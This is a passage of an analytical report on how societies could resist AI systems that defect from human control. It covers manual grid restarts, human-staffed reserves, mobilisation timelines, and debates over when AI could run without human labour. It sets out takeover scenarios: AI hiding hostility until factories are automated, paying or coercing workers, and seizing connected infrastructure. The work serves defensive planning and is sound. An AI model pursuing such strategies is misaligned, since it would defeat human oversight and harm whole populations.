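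The argument has some weak points, which the paper partly concedes. A large model runs slowly when spread over distant machines, and its copies would have to move a lot of data unnoticed. When the paper was written in 2025, there was no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous system of this kind, and the paper judged that existing tools were still weakest at deciding what to attack. AI has become much better at hacking since then. But manual fallbacks would be justified even in a milder version of the paper's scenario, because a few weeks of repeated intrusions could outlast the fuel and batteries that a repair depends on.

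### Exercises and official programmes

American rules require grid operators to train their control room staff in restoration every year and test black-start generators at least once every three years. Field workers who would have unusual duties in a restart must get at least two hours of training every two years, which is very little for a skill they are unlikely to use between sessions. In 2017, FERC recommended that utilities practise restarting without SCADA and with their normal communications down. It also suggested keeping portable networks and extra satellite phones for the crews.

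GridEx, the industry's largest exercise, brings together utilities and government agencies across North America every two years. Participants test their plans and contacts against an imagined attack, but they don't turn off the real grid. In 2018, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had engineers try to restart a small isolated grid on Plum Island, off the coast of New York, while a team of hackers worked against them. That is the nearest thing to a rehearsal of a contested black start, but it covered only a few substations and used expert crews, so it can't show how an ordinary utility would cope across a whole state.

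The American military has also disconnected some of its bases from the public grid to test whether their generators can carry the load. Because the power is really cut, these exercises tend to reveal equipment that people wrongly thought had backup power. But they usually last only hours, and a base can refill its fuel tanks afterwards.

Europe is moving in the same direction after the Iberian blackout. According to Digital Substation, the expert panel's report led to calls for compulsory black-start tests every three years, or whenever a power station changes important control equipment. The panel also wanted grid operators' telecommunications to keep working for at least 24 hours without outside power, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). That would have been long enough in April 2025, but not for a restart after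 an attack, which might take days or weeks.

### The case for analogue redundancy, and its cost

Dubber and Lazar want operators to have equipment that no software can reach, as well as emergency plans. They recommend dividing networks into segments so that an intruder in a water plant can't move on to the power supply. They also recommend giving water and energy systems local controls that people can use when the network is down or can't be trusted. Governments and companies should keep manual signalling systems, recovery instructions that can be used offline, and paper copies of critical records. Dubber and Lazar do not propose running everything by hand in normal times.

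Much of this advice is old. Dubber and Lazar say companies often ignore it because following it is expensive and complex, or because they trust their digital defences too much. Dubber and Lazar don't estimate the cost, which depends heavily on who does the work.

Suppose a country wants two people at each of 5,000 essential sites, such as substations, pumping stations and fuel depots, around the clock. With 12-hour shifts, it needs 20,000 people. Hiring them full time at $150,000 each would cost $3 billion a year. Giving people who already work in the industry five days of training a year, at $600 a day, would cost $60 million. The training would pay for itself if it prevented $6 billion of damage once a century. Dubber and Lazar put the damage from two pieces of malware in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, at more than $14 billion.

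The cheap plan relies on companies still employing enough technicians, so automation could make it more expensive. A utility that replaces its field crews with robots and remote monitoring saves their wages every year, but it also loses the people it would have trained for its fallback, which then costs the full $150,000 per person. Individual companies have little reason to account for this cost, because most of the harm from a long blackout would fall on others. Regulators would probably have to require minimum staffing, as they already require black-start tests.

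Old technology is easy to confuse with analogue redundancy. The FAA still uses floppy disks and paper slips, and staff sometimes 3D-print spare parts for machines that nobody makes any more. This old equipment did not prevent the November grounding, because the old copper line was part of the same network as the new fibre. A useful backup has to be separate from the main system, and its owners have to maintain it just as carefully. After the grounding, the Trump administration raised its request for modernising air traffic control from $30 billion to $50 billion. A newer network should fail less often, but controllers will then have less practice at working without it unless some of the money pays for that practice.

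Manual controls add some risk. A control that lets an engineer override a computer also lets an intruder or a careless employee do so, and people make more mistakes than a well-designed relay. Locks, guards and a second person can reduce this danger. The extra accidents would be frequent and visible, while the benefit would appear only in a crisis that may never come, so operators will always be tempted to remove the controls.

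Communications are the sensible place to start. In almost every case here, people could still do the physical work if someone told them what to do, and the 2023 telephone hotline failed because it lacked capacity, not because people lacked skill. Radios with their own power supply, printed contact lists and agreed ways to verify callers would cost little compared with spare transformers or standing crews, and the army, the police and the grid could all use them.

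## Human-staffed forces and the time needed to rebuild them

People who restart a power grid or a waterworks by hand need protection while they work. Soldiers and police could protect them and retake sites that defecting machines hold, but only in units that can move, communicate and fight without AI. A country can maintain such a human-staffed force in peacetime or try to build one after a defection. Building one afterwards could take from a few weeks to several years, depending on the weapons, records and trained people the country has left.

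### What the force needs besides people

In February 2022 Ukraine had more willing people than it could equip. Its Territorial Defence Forces, a branch of local reservists and volunteers, had existed as a unified body for less than two months when Russia invaded. Anyone with an identity card could join, and about 50,000 people had joined by the end of the third day, according to RUSI's *Ukraine's Territorial Defence Forces*. The Moscow Times' *Kyiv's Ragtag Volunteer Force Fights Stealth Invader* (2022) describes a historian guarding a bridge underpass in Kyiv with an assault rifle, though he had never fired one and somebody else had loaded it for him.

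The new force was badly short of radios, vehicles and body armour. It had none of the artillery, mortars and air defences it was due by law, and some of its officers could not plan an operation. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting* (Zabrodskyi et al.) reports that these units were often an impediment at first, because there had been no time to connect them to the army's chain of command. A human-staffed force therefore needs trained leaders, its own communications, weapons that work without AI, and fuel and ammunition under human guard.

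The weapons can still contain computers. Ukrainian gunners use a mapping program called Kropyva, which cut the time they needed to hit an unplanned target by two-thirds. A reserve could keep simple software like this on devices that never connect to an outside network, as long as its gunners also practise with paper maps. Radios are harder to do without. Ukraine's territorial units had trouble working with the rest of the army partly because they had so few radios.

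Stockpiles need guards because they are easy to destroy. Between 2014 and 2018, six explosions at Ukrainian arsenals, which Zabrodskyi et al. attribute to Russian sabotage, destroyed more than 210,000 tonnes of ammunition. The army fired about 70,000 tonnes in five years of war in the Donbas. When the full-scale invasion began, Ukraine had enough artillery ammunition for just over six weeks of intense fighting, and each brigade at the eastern front had about ten days' supply. British stocks would have lasted about a week at Ukraine's rate of fire, according to an estimate in RUSI's *Military briefing* (2022).

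Leaders take the longest to replace, since an army can't turn a recruit into an experienced sergeant in a few months. Shortly before the invasion, IWPR reported that Ukraine planned to keep 10,000 career soldiers as a core and add 120,000 reservists, who would have to report for duty within 24 hours of a mobilisation. RUSI recommends keeping this two-tier design and training reservists for 120 hours a year. If a full-time soldier works 2,000 hours a year, training all 120,000 reservists would take as many paid hours as employing 7,200 full-time soldiers, so the whole force of 130,000 would cost about as much in wages as 17,200 full-time soldiers. Its weapons and depots would cost extra.

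### Would anyone pay for two arsenals?

Responsible Statecraft's *What happens if the robot army is defeated?* asks what a government would do after losing a front line of robots, and what weapons people would carry if it sent them in next. The essay describes parallel fleets of digital and analogue weapons as hard to imagine armed forces maintaining. It predicts that the Pentagon will spend most of its procurement money on autonomous or "optionally manned" systems, such as the XM30 infantry fighting vehicle. People would be in a worse position after a joint defection than in the essay's scenario, because the robots would still be there and fighting them.

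A full second arsenal looks unaffordable, but a country might be able to afford a smaller one built from equipment its army already owns. Before the invasion, Ukraine calculated that it could modernise three or four battalions of old tanks for the price of one battalion of new ones, so it upgraded the old ones. A country that replaces crewed tanks with robotic ones could likewise keep some of the crewed tanks.

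It would also have to look after them. RUSI's *Understanding Russia's Mobilisation* reports that in 2018 Russia kept 40 bases for storing and repairing equipment, each meant to hold everything a complete formation needed. One Russian expert said that few had enough staff. Vehicles in short-term storage can be ready within hours if technicians regularly check their batteries, spare parts and weapon sights. Those in long-term storage need several stages of work before anyone knows whether they still run. Satellite pictures show vast tank graveyards, so the number of old tanks is a poor guide to how many would be usable.

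Armies could avoid some of this expense by buying vehicles that a crew can operate after removing the AI. This takes more than a seat and a steering wheel, because one failure can spread through tightly connected systems. Responsible Statecraft gives the example of an F-35 whose pilot ejected over South Carolina in 2023 after a single electrical fault disabled its radios, transponder, navigation and helmet display. An optionally manned vehicle would be part of a human-staffed force only if its crew could take out the AI computer and then drive, aim and fire. An army could test this at an ordinary exercise.

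### Five stages of rebuilding

Rebuilding a force involves deciding to mobilise, calling people up, training them, and equipping and supplying them. In past cases, the time needed for each stage has varied considerably.

| Stage | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | US extension of the draft after the Korean War began, 1950 | 5 days |
| Decision | From Roosevelt's call for compulsory service to a signed draft law, 1940 | About 3 months |
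| Call-up | First Ukrainian territorial units in action, 2022 | 3 to 4 hours |
| Call-up | Russia's 300,000 reservists, 2022 | 37 days |
| Call-up | First US draftees after the 1940 law | 63 days |
| Call-up | First US draftees under present plans | 193 days |
| Training | US infantry course, 2026 | 18 weeks |
| Equipment | Vehicles in well-kept short-term storage | Hours |
| Equipment | Restarting production of Stinger missiles from 2022 | About 4 years |

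The American plan for conscription is slow. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Selective Service System and Draft Registration*, the Pentagon wants the first conscripts 193 days after mobilisation and 100,000 by day 210. The Pentagon set these targets in 1994 and has not updated them, although officials still called them realistic in 2018. In 1940 the government inducted its first conscripts in 63 days, partly because a committee of Army and Navy officers had kept a draft law and regulations ready for years.

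*Back to the Drafting Board* (2024), a study by the think tank CNAS, examined whether the United States could still run a draft. Four teams tried on paper to raise 100,000 conscripts. Federal Times' *Social media among many barriers to bringing back a draft, report says* (2024) reports that the team with the most favourable assumptions took 211 days. The team with realistic assumptions took 402 days, and the team with the worst took 1,336. A team that had to restart the draft agency from scratch took only 223 days. This suggests that public cooperation and legal challenges matter more than whether the agency already exists, though the exercise was too small to prove it.

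Katherine Kuzminski, the study's main author, warned of "a lot of ability to sow confusion" on the first day of a draft, for example through a viral video or false claims about a local draft board. A hostile AI could do this in every town at once and also send forged notices. The Selective Service System, which runs the draft, moved all its email accounts and its internal website to Microsoft's cloud in 2023, according to its *Annual Report to the Congress of the United States* (2024). This move made the agency more exposed. But it also has about 8,500 local volunteers, who could do much of the work in person if they had printed lists of the 15.2 million registered men.

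In 2022 Russia drafted people faster than it could train them. It had drafted more than 200,000 within two weeks, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian defence chief* (2022). By 28 October it had drafted 300,000, of whom 82,000 were already in the combat zone, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia declares mobilisation for Ukraine complete* (2022). Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Is Mobilization Really Over in Russia?* counts only 3,000 instructors, or one for every 100 recruits. If each instructor could properly train 20 people at a time in an eight-week course, training all 300,000 would have taken five courses, or 40 weeks. Russia instead sent many to the front after a few weeks.

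An army could shorten its training in an emergency, but it would still need places to train people. American infantry training lasted 14 weeks until the Army extended it to 22 (Brading, 2019, *22-week infantry OSUT set to increase lethality*), and it now takes 18 (U.S. Army, 2026, *198th Infantry Brigade Ceremony Information*). *Army to extend 1-station unit training for Infantry Soldiers* (Suits, 2018) reported that the infantry school trained about 17,000 soldiers a year in 2018. At that rate, training 100,000 recruits would take almost six years. Many conscripts would do other jobs, and the Army could open more courses, but opening more courses would take instructors away from fighting units.

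Reopening a closed weapons factory takes even longer. The United States had not bought new Stinger anti-aircraft missiles for nearly two decades when it ordered more in 2022. The manufacturer, Raytheon, had to redesign parts that were no longer made and call back retired engineers. It expected the first deliveries in 2026. Even open factories take years to expand. American production of 155 mm artillery shells rose from about 14,000 a month in early 2022 to about 40,000 in late 2024.

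Some of these stages can overlap. Recruits can't train before they arrive, but other people can take weapons out of storage and move ammunition in the meantime. The total time is therefore

T = decision + max(call-up + training, equipment, supply).

Only the slowest of the parallel tasks affects the total rebuilding time. If recruits need five months to arrive and train, it makes no difference whether their rifles are ready in one month or four.

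### A prepared and an unprepared country

In a hypothetical case, the automated forces of two countries defect on the same day. The prepared country has 10,000 career soldiers and 120,000 trained reservists with their own radios, weapons in local short-term storage and six weeks of ammunition. The unprepared country replaced nearly all its soldiers with machines years ago. It has veterans, privately owned guns, civilian lorries and some old equipment in long-term storage.

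Suppose leaders in the prepared country take two days to understand what has happened and order a mobilisation. Reservists then report within a day and train together for a week. Meanwhile, others distribute weapons in two days and supplies in three. The force is ready after 2 + max(1 + 7, 2, 3) = 10 days, though the units nearest important sites could guard them much sooner.

The unprepared country takes a week to decide. If it calls up veterans as fast as Russia did, retrains them for four weeks, and has light weapons and supplies ready by the time they finish, its first organised force is ready after 7 + 37 + 28 = 72 days. People with no military experience would need an 18-week course and would be ready after 170 days. If the call-up were as slow as in the American plan, even the veterans would not be ready for 228 days. If the country wants missiles or armoured vehicles from factories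 it has closed, the force would take about four years because of the time needed to produce them.

Meanwhile, everyday supplies are running down. As a rough guide for a rich country, shops hold a few days' food and households another week or two. Many waterworks receive treatment chemicals every week or two, and commercial tanks hold about a month's petrol and diesel at normal use.

| Days since defection | Prepared country | Unprepared country | Stocks if deliveries stop |
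|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Reservists report and start guarding depots and waterworks | Volunteers gather with their own guns but few shared radios | Shops begin to run short |
| 10 | The full force is ready | Veterans are starting to report | Some waterworks run out of chemicals |
| 30 | Troops escort supplies and retake nearby sites | The call-up is still going on | Fuel is nearly gone at normal use |
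| 50–55 | Artillery ammunition runs out if fighting has been constant | Veterans are retraining | Most homes have run out of food |
| 72 | The force depends on new or captured ammunition | The first veterans are ready with light weapons | Only rationing and manual deliveries remain |
| 170 | As above | The first new recruits are ready | As above |

People can stretch the stocks by delivering part of the normal supply by hand. If a stock lasts *S* days without deliveries, and manual deliveries provide a fraction *m* of normal use, it lasts *S*/(1 − *m*) days. To make a ten-day stock of water chemicals last until day 72, people would have to deliver 86 percent of normal use by hand. For a 30-day fuel stock, they would have to deliver only 58 percent, or the country could cut its fuel use by 58 percent instead. Water is therefore the more urgent problem, although people can boil untreated water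 if they have fuel.

The prepared country's troops arrive in time to protect these deliveries. In the unprepared country, drivers, engineers and local police would have to keep people alive for two months before any army could help. Calling up veterans too quickly could make this harder by taking drivers and electricians away from their jobs. In 2023 the draft agency held a workshop on this competition for workers, asking other American agencies which workers they would need in a major war.

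The unprepared country might also have fewer veterans than it expects. Ukraine had a very large pool of them in 2022, partly because poor pay and short contracts had driven many soldiers out of the army, which left units short of specialists and cost the ministry a great deal in training. An army that employs a tenth as many people will eventually produce about a tenth as many veterans, and those who left before it automated will grow too old to fight. A country that relies on this pool has a few decades to use it or replace it.

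### The pressure to cut the reserve

A human-staffed reserve that can't defeat automated enemies looks like a waste of money that could have bought better machines. It does very little in peacetime and might be destroyed in days in an ordinary war against another country's robots. A government short of money would probably cut it first.

This pressure can be strong even in a country under direct threat. Ukraine had been fighting Russian forces since 2014, yet Zabrodskyi et al. say that it found it hard to invest in a large territorial defence force because of the cost relative to the force's immediate usefulness. After 2008, Russia disbanded many of the units that maintained its old mobilisation system.

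The United States has kept its draft agency for decades, but mostly to maintain a list of men who could be drafted. The agency has about 120 full-time staff, and in 2023 it made the first major update to its response plan in at least 14 years. The country held its last big mobilisation exercises between 1978 and 1982, and the Pentagon last published a master mobilisation plan in 1988. ABC News' *What to know about the automatic system to register young men* (2026) puts the agency's budget at $30 million a year, and this low cost may be why it has survived.

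Recent reforms have focused on the draft registration list. A law signed in December 2025 requires the government to register young men automatically by December 2026. The Selective Service withdrew its proposed rules for doing so in July 2026, according to *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for ‘Automatic’ Draft Registration* (Hasbrouck, 2026). About 84 percent of eligible men were already registered in 2023, so a complete list would do little to speed up a draft that lacks instructors and weapons.

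The territorial force's record after April 2022 also supports the objection. Once Russia began to advance behind heavy artillery, units armed at best with anti-tank missiles and grenade launchers sometimes had to abandon their positions. An automated army that could find and hit such units faster than Russian gunners did would presumably cause them more trouble.

### What a weaker force could still do

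In the first month, however, the same force had attacked Russian supply columns, led the defence of Sumy and helped to keep Russia from quickly isolating Ukrainian cities. Russian troops had spread themselves along too many routes and expected little resistance. Defecting machines might also be overstretched in the first days, scattered over hundreds of bases and trying to hold power stations and data centres that are far apart.

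Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit times the square of the number of units, so a small reserve can defeat parts of a much stronger force that is spread out. Suppose 1,000 machines hold 50 sites, with 20 at each, and a machine in a defensive position is 20 times as effective as a human-staffed unit. If the machines gathered in one place, people would need about 4,500 units to beat them, and a reserve of 200 would lose. But each site has a strength of 20 × 20² = 8,000, while the reserve has 200² = 40,000. The reserve could take four sites one after another and still have about 89 units.

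An attack by the human reserve works only if the other machines don't arrive in time. Drones travel faster than infantry, so the reserve would do best to attack sites it can disable quickly, such as the substations supplying a data centre, rather than sites it has to hold for months. Four of 50 sites could be enough if people choose the right ones.

Soldiers can also exploit mistakes that AI systems make and people would not. Steckler recounts how US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. Both sides in Ukraine use inflatable decoys, fake bunkers and cloaks that hide body heat, and China reportedly trains soldiers to confuse enemy AI. Fewer of these tricks will work on better models, so a reserve would have to keep testing them against current systems.

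A reserve might also deter a defection. CNAS argues that a draft can't win the first battle but should help win the last, and that an enemy who expects a long war may decide not to start it. That reasoning applies better to a rival state than to an AI that expects to win within a week. Such an AI would have to take account of 130,000 people who report the next day, but would have little reason to worry about conscripts who arrive after six months.

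Ukraine's experience shows the risk of relying on a reserve force for deterrence. Before the invasion, the commander of Ukraine's territorial forces suggested that a mass volunteer militia could be decisive in discouraging Russia, according to IWPR. Russia invaded anyway, and Zabrodskyi et al. list Russia's estimate of how many reservists Ukraine could mobilise among its major planning errors. A reserve can't deter an opponent who doesn't know how strong it is. An AI with access to personnel and maintenance records might judge a reserve's strength more accurately than Russia did. This would strengthen deterrence if the reserve were in good condition, but eliminate it if, for example, half the vehicles didn't work.

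### Keeping human forces by agreement

Each country has a reason to cut its human-staffed force if its rivals are spending everything on machines. An agreement could reduce that pressure by having every country bear the cost of keeping one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) suggests that the best form of arms control might be for each nation to insist that its adversaries keep human control of their militaries. It argues that fully autonomous forces, which might pursue military aims without any human compassion, would be more dangerous to everyone, even if governments don't trust each other's soldiers.

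Fujimoto and Benz's proposal concerns human control in general. A promise to keep a person in charge of every weapon would be very hard to check, because inspectors can't tell from outside whether that person makes real decisions. Fujimoto and Benz stress that nobody can yet inspect an AI model and prove how it will behave. They contrast this with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors distinguished banned Soviet missiles from permitted ones by measuring their neutron radiation.

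An agreement to keep human-staffed units would be easier to verify. Inspectors could count soldiers, visit depots and watch crews drive tanks with the AI computers removed. A government could still cheat by training its reservists badly or keeping extra robots elsewhere, but it could not easily fake a brigade that has to take part in an exercise. The agreement would also protect against the bargain between rival military AIs that Cotra feared, since each country would keep some forces that neither AI could bring into the bargain.

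A treaty on human-staffed reserves would face serious obstacles. A country that shows inspectors where its reserve is weak also shows an enemy where to attack. A small country facing a large one may need the extra strength automation gives it, and may refuse to spend a fixed share of its budget on soldiers. The political climate is also unfavorable to new treaties. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

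Fujimoto and Benz describe a more modest approach from the Cold War, in which rivals reduced risk by sharing information without agreeing to limits. Two governments could invite each other's officers to watch their reserves mobilise with AI systems switched off. They would not have to reveal any code, and each would learn how long its own call-up really takes.

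## How long defecting AI systems could run without human labour

After a defection, supplies would run down for both machines and people. Data centres need technicians to replace failed parts and keep the cooling running. Power stations need operators, and most also need fuel. Drones need people to repair and rearm them, and the factories that make advanced chips employ thousands of workers. People could resist by refusing to do this work, or by cutting off electricity, fuel and spare parts. How well this works depends on how long the machines can run without human labour.

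### Strikes and blockades

In March 1920 rebel German troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as head of a new government. Workers answered with a general strike that stopped much of the city's transport, gas and electricity, and many officials refused to carry out Kapp's orders. His government collapsed within five days.

Kapp needed a whole country to work for him, but defecting AI systems might need only some data centres and the power stations that supply them. A strike everywhere else would therefore hurt people more than it hurt the AI systems. A strike limited to those sites would spare hospitals and waterworks, but it would involve far fewer workers, and the AI systems might be able to replace them or force them to stay.

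People could also cut off supplies by force. In a paper for RAND, Vermeer explores three ways the United States might act alone, at short notice, against a rogue AI spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse from high in the atmosphere, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools. The pulse and the shutdown would also damage or disconnect equipment that people need to recover. Refusing to repair the machines does less harm, and workers can resume repairs on the day they regain control.

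Carl Shulman told Patel that people could physically destroy an AI's servers until it either controlled human society or had infrastructure that worked without people. He thought dependence on global supply chains would constrain AI systems that showed their hostility early, but would do little against systems that hid it while people built automated factories for them. In his view, the supply chain protects people mainly by giving governments a chance to regulate AI development beforehand.

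### The industry behind self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, a January 2026 post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips it runs on and the robots, power stations and factories that support them.

To avoid shutting down, such a population would have to repair and eventually replace its power network, its chips and the buildings that house them. Cotra pictures swarms of robots doing this work. To grow, it could at first make its software more efficient, so that more copies run on the same hardware. After that it would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips onto the wafers with lithography machines, and build more data centres and power stations. Over longer periods it would need substitutes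 for scarce materials and ways to cope with its own industrial pollution and with dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

The definition of self-sufficiency depends on what people have deployed as well as on what AI can do. An AI capable of running every power station would not be self-sufficient if people still ran them, though Cotra accepts that it might find a creative way to take over. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption in the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The industry is lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and AI companies could buy or replace suppliers that were slow to automate.

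In January 2026 Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and probably would within ten. She also expected a confusing period in which AI systems do most of the work and nobody knows how replaceable the remaining people are. A government could then easily misjudge how much a strike would achieve.

### Cotra and Lee on robots and factories

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, expects self-sufficiency much later. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, he gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

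Lee's main evidence is how slowly working robots have spread. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's sidewalk robots deliver lunches on a university campus, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The robots needed no major breakthrough, and the company has grown a great deal, but they are still far from everywhere. Ten years ago, he says, the driverless-car company Waymo could handle 99 percent of cases, but predicting how long the rest would take proved very hard.

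Cotra and Lee agree that current humanoid robots are not very useful, but disagree about why. Cotra suspects that software is the bigger problem, in which case better AI could make many existing robots useful. Lee blames the hardware, noting that a human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and that a human body can work for decades. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would not be economically viable, however good its software was.

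Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months, though most buyers wanted them for research or marketing. If demand soared at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If output then doubled every year, the total would pass 100 million six to nine years after the surge began. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cost-effective robots.

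These figures favour Cotra on manufacturing, but they do not resolve Lee's point about repairs. If factories made 10 million robots a year and each lasted a year, about 10 million would be working at any time. If each lasted only a week and nobody could repair it, that number would fall to about 190,000. The forecasts also assume that people run the factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, and that new factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. The world's current output of precision gearboxes would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. The estimates leave out how much robots that helped build more robots would speed up the later stages.

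The evidence is mixed on whether robots need complex hands for dexterous work. Tesla's current design uses roughly 50 actuators in each hand, which suggests that its engineers think dexterity requires complicated hardware. But the company Physical Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers, so better software can sometimes make up for a crude hand.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

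Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in workers' heads. For example, a technician in Taiwan may know which settings prevent a fault in one particular machine.

Cotra replied that companies may already have trained AI on this knowledge, because automating the technician's job would be profitable. She added that AI systems may also become such good learners that they could start out doing the job badly and improve by trial and error. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, said that a shortage of trained staff holds back new chip factories, which gives their owners a strong reason to automate. Lee was less sure, since the factories have probably automated most of the routine work and the remaining difficulty may lie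 in passing on expertise.

Chip factories also depend on thousands of less profitable products, and Collier asked why anyone would bother to automate those. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of them, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from very broad training. Lee expects cheaper, specialised robots to do 95 to 99 percent of each job, with a person doing the rest. Those people would be spread all over the world, because someone would have to be at each site, such as a mine in Chile that supplies a vital material.

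This last part of Lee's case seems the strongest. AI systems that defected today would have to automate the unprofitable links in the supply chain as well as the profitable ones, because a missing seal or chemical can stop a factory just as a missing chip designer can. But the argument is weaker if the machines can run on stockpiled supplies for years.

Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how good they are. Lee is particularly interested in their cost and ease of repair. If robots improve quickly but few of them are humanoid, he will take that as a sign that people are still essential. Cotra would also count specialised machines. She wants someone to map the whole AI supply chain, work out what people and robots each do in it, and track how many people could die without affecting the AI systems. She guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes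 tens of millions of people.

Other forecasts fall between theirs. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation and expects AI-controlled robots to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

Cotra also sees a route that needs few ordinary robots, in which very capable AI systems could direct laboratory research until they had tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently smart AI would probably find some way to do without human labour, but thinks it might take decades. Nobody has built such machines, so estimates of how long this would take are mostly guesswork.

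### When people only get in the way

Self-sufficiency is a low bar in one respect, because the machines may be terribly slow without people. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, defines three levels of automation for an industry by asking what would happen if people or machines left it:

- Adequacy: without people, the machines can still produce something.
- Parity: losing the AI would slow the industry more than losing all the people.
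- Supremacy: production would rise if the people left.

Farming has not reached adequacy, because without people tractors and harvesters would stand idle and output would fall by 100 percent. Cotra thinks output would probably fall by well over 90 percent without the machines. The two losses don't have to add up to 100, so people and machines can each depend heavily on the other. An army's high dependence on AI therefore does not show that the AI could operate without the army's mechanics.

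AI has reached supremacy in chess, because a human partner no longer improves its play. Cotra applies the same test to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power stations. She expects AI to reach supremacy in AI research first, which would produce systems that learn physical skills from much less data. It would reach supremacy in production once companies had deployed those systems in enough places and built enough robots for them to operate.

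Cotra writes on Planned Obsolescence that by the time AI production reaches supremacy, people would be worse than useless at any physical task with a measurable outcome, such as mining ore or blowing something up. She also expects every country to rely wholly on an automated military by then, so a takeover would be trivial for AI systems that wanted one.

Her conclusion combines an ability, production supremacy, with a policy of giving up human soldiers. Production supremacy would not by itself stop a government from keeping them. But human soldiers would add nothing to a loyal machine army, and defectors who controlled the factories could replace their losses far faster than people could replace theirs. A human-staffed reserve would have little chance unless it could stop production in the first days. Production supremacy is therefore a good marker of when resistance would be hopeless, but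 defection could become irresistible well before then.

### Control without self-sufficiency

AI Impacts argues that AI systems that attacked present society and killed everyone would probably doom themselves, because they would still depend on human labour. Writing in Scientific American, Vermeer lists the ability to operate without people among four things an AI would need to cause human extinction. Taking control does not require that ability, because people who are still alive can work. Cotra accepts that AI systems might rule the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks.

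Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies to Vermeer that an AI in control could order some people to act against others, and would not need to hurry. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* agrees that an AI could rule by enslaving people, but adds that it would stay vulnerable because it would need constant electricity and a few data centres that people could bomb or sabotage. In its scenario, an AI secretly takes over one country and spends about a year building robotic industry there, with chip factories as the main difficulty. Denain and Rivière's figures suggest this would take far longer.

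Recent warnings also imply that a takeover would come long before AI systems could do without human labour. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within a year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises his scenario as one in which billions of AI copies take over internet-connected infrastructure and then overthrow the US government. Factories will make only about 64,000 humanoid robots in 2026 if production has kept doubling every six months. Unless AI systems rapidly invented something better, they would need a great many human workers after such a takeover.

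Defecting AI systems could hire some human workers. Shulman suggested that an AI could steal cryptocurrency and pay people who did not know whom they were working for, though he doubted that tens of billions of dollars would build a nation-scale military. $20 billion would pay 400,000 workers $50,000 each for a year. That might be plenty to run a group of data centres, but it is far fewer than the tens of millions in Cotra's estimate. Hired workers could also quit if they learned who was employing them.

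Coercing workers gets easier as AI systems need fewer of them. Suppose each worker lives with two other people, and controlling these households takes 20 enforcers per 1,000 residents, the highest of Quinlivan's ratios. Thirty million workers and their households would need 1.8 million enforcers, in many countries at once, while 10,000 workers and their households would need 600. Forced labour might need closer supervision than ordinary policing, because a resentful engineer can do expensive damage, but the smaller workforce would still need far fewer enforcers. Cotra says a small number of coerced people or willing defectors becomes very relevant to a takeover once AI systems need only thousands or hundreds of workers.

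Lee thinks people wearing cameras and earpieces could carry out an AI's physical work a decade or more before robots could replace them. He expects this would take tens of millions of people, and hopes they would refuse. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Their disagreement about the number of people may matter more for resistance than their disagreement about full self-sufficiency, because that number determines whether the AIs would have to control whole countries or a few towns.

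### The two clocks

After a defection, the machines have a limited time *M* before they run short of power, parts or working robots. People need a time *T* to rebuild a force that can retake the machines' sites. If *M* is shorter than *T*, people may not need the force, provided they can survive and keep refusing to work until the machines stop. If *M* is longer, the force will face working machines, which may attack it while it assembles.

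The model used earlier for repairing substations also applies to this force. Suppose people assemble it at a steady rate that would finish the job in *T* days, and the machines kill, capture or scatter a fraction *q* of its members each day. The force stops growing when it reaches

1 / (qT)

of the size people need, so they never finish if *q* is at least 1/*T*. An unprepared country that needs 72 days would never finish if it lost 1.4 percent a day. A prepared country that needs ten days could withstand losses of almost 10 percent. A slow mobilisation therefore gives the machines more time and also lets them stop it with weaker attacks.

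Defecting AI systems can run only until the first essential supply runs out. These two invented cases have the same robots and the same unprepared country, but the machines' sites are very different. The numbers are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, because good data are lacking on how long robots and data centres would last without maintenance.

| Assumption | Isolated data centre | Data centre with a dam and captive workers |
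|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Generators with 10 days of fuel at full load | A dam inside the guarded area supplies everything |
| Computing | Machines run a quarter of their chips to save fuel | 10 percent of the chips fail each year, and the machines need half |
| Robot guards | 1,000, of which they need 400 | 1,000, of which they need 400 |
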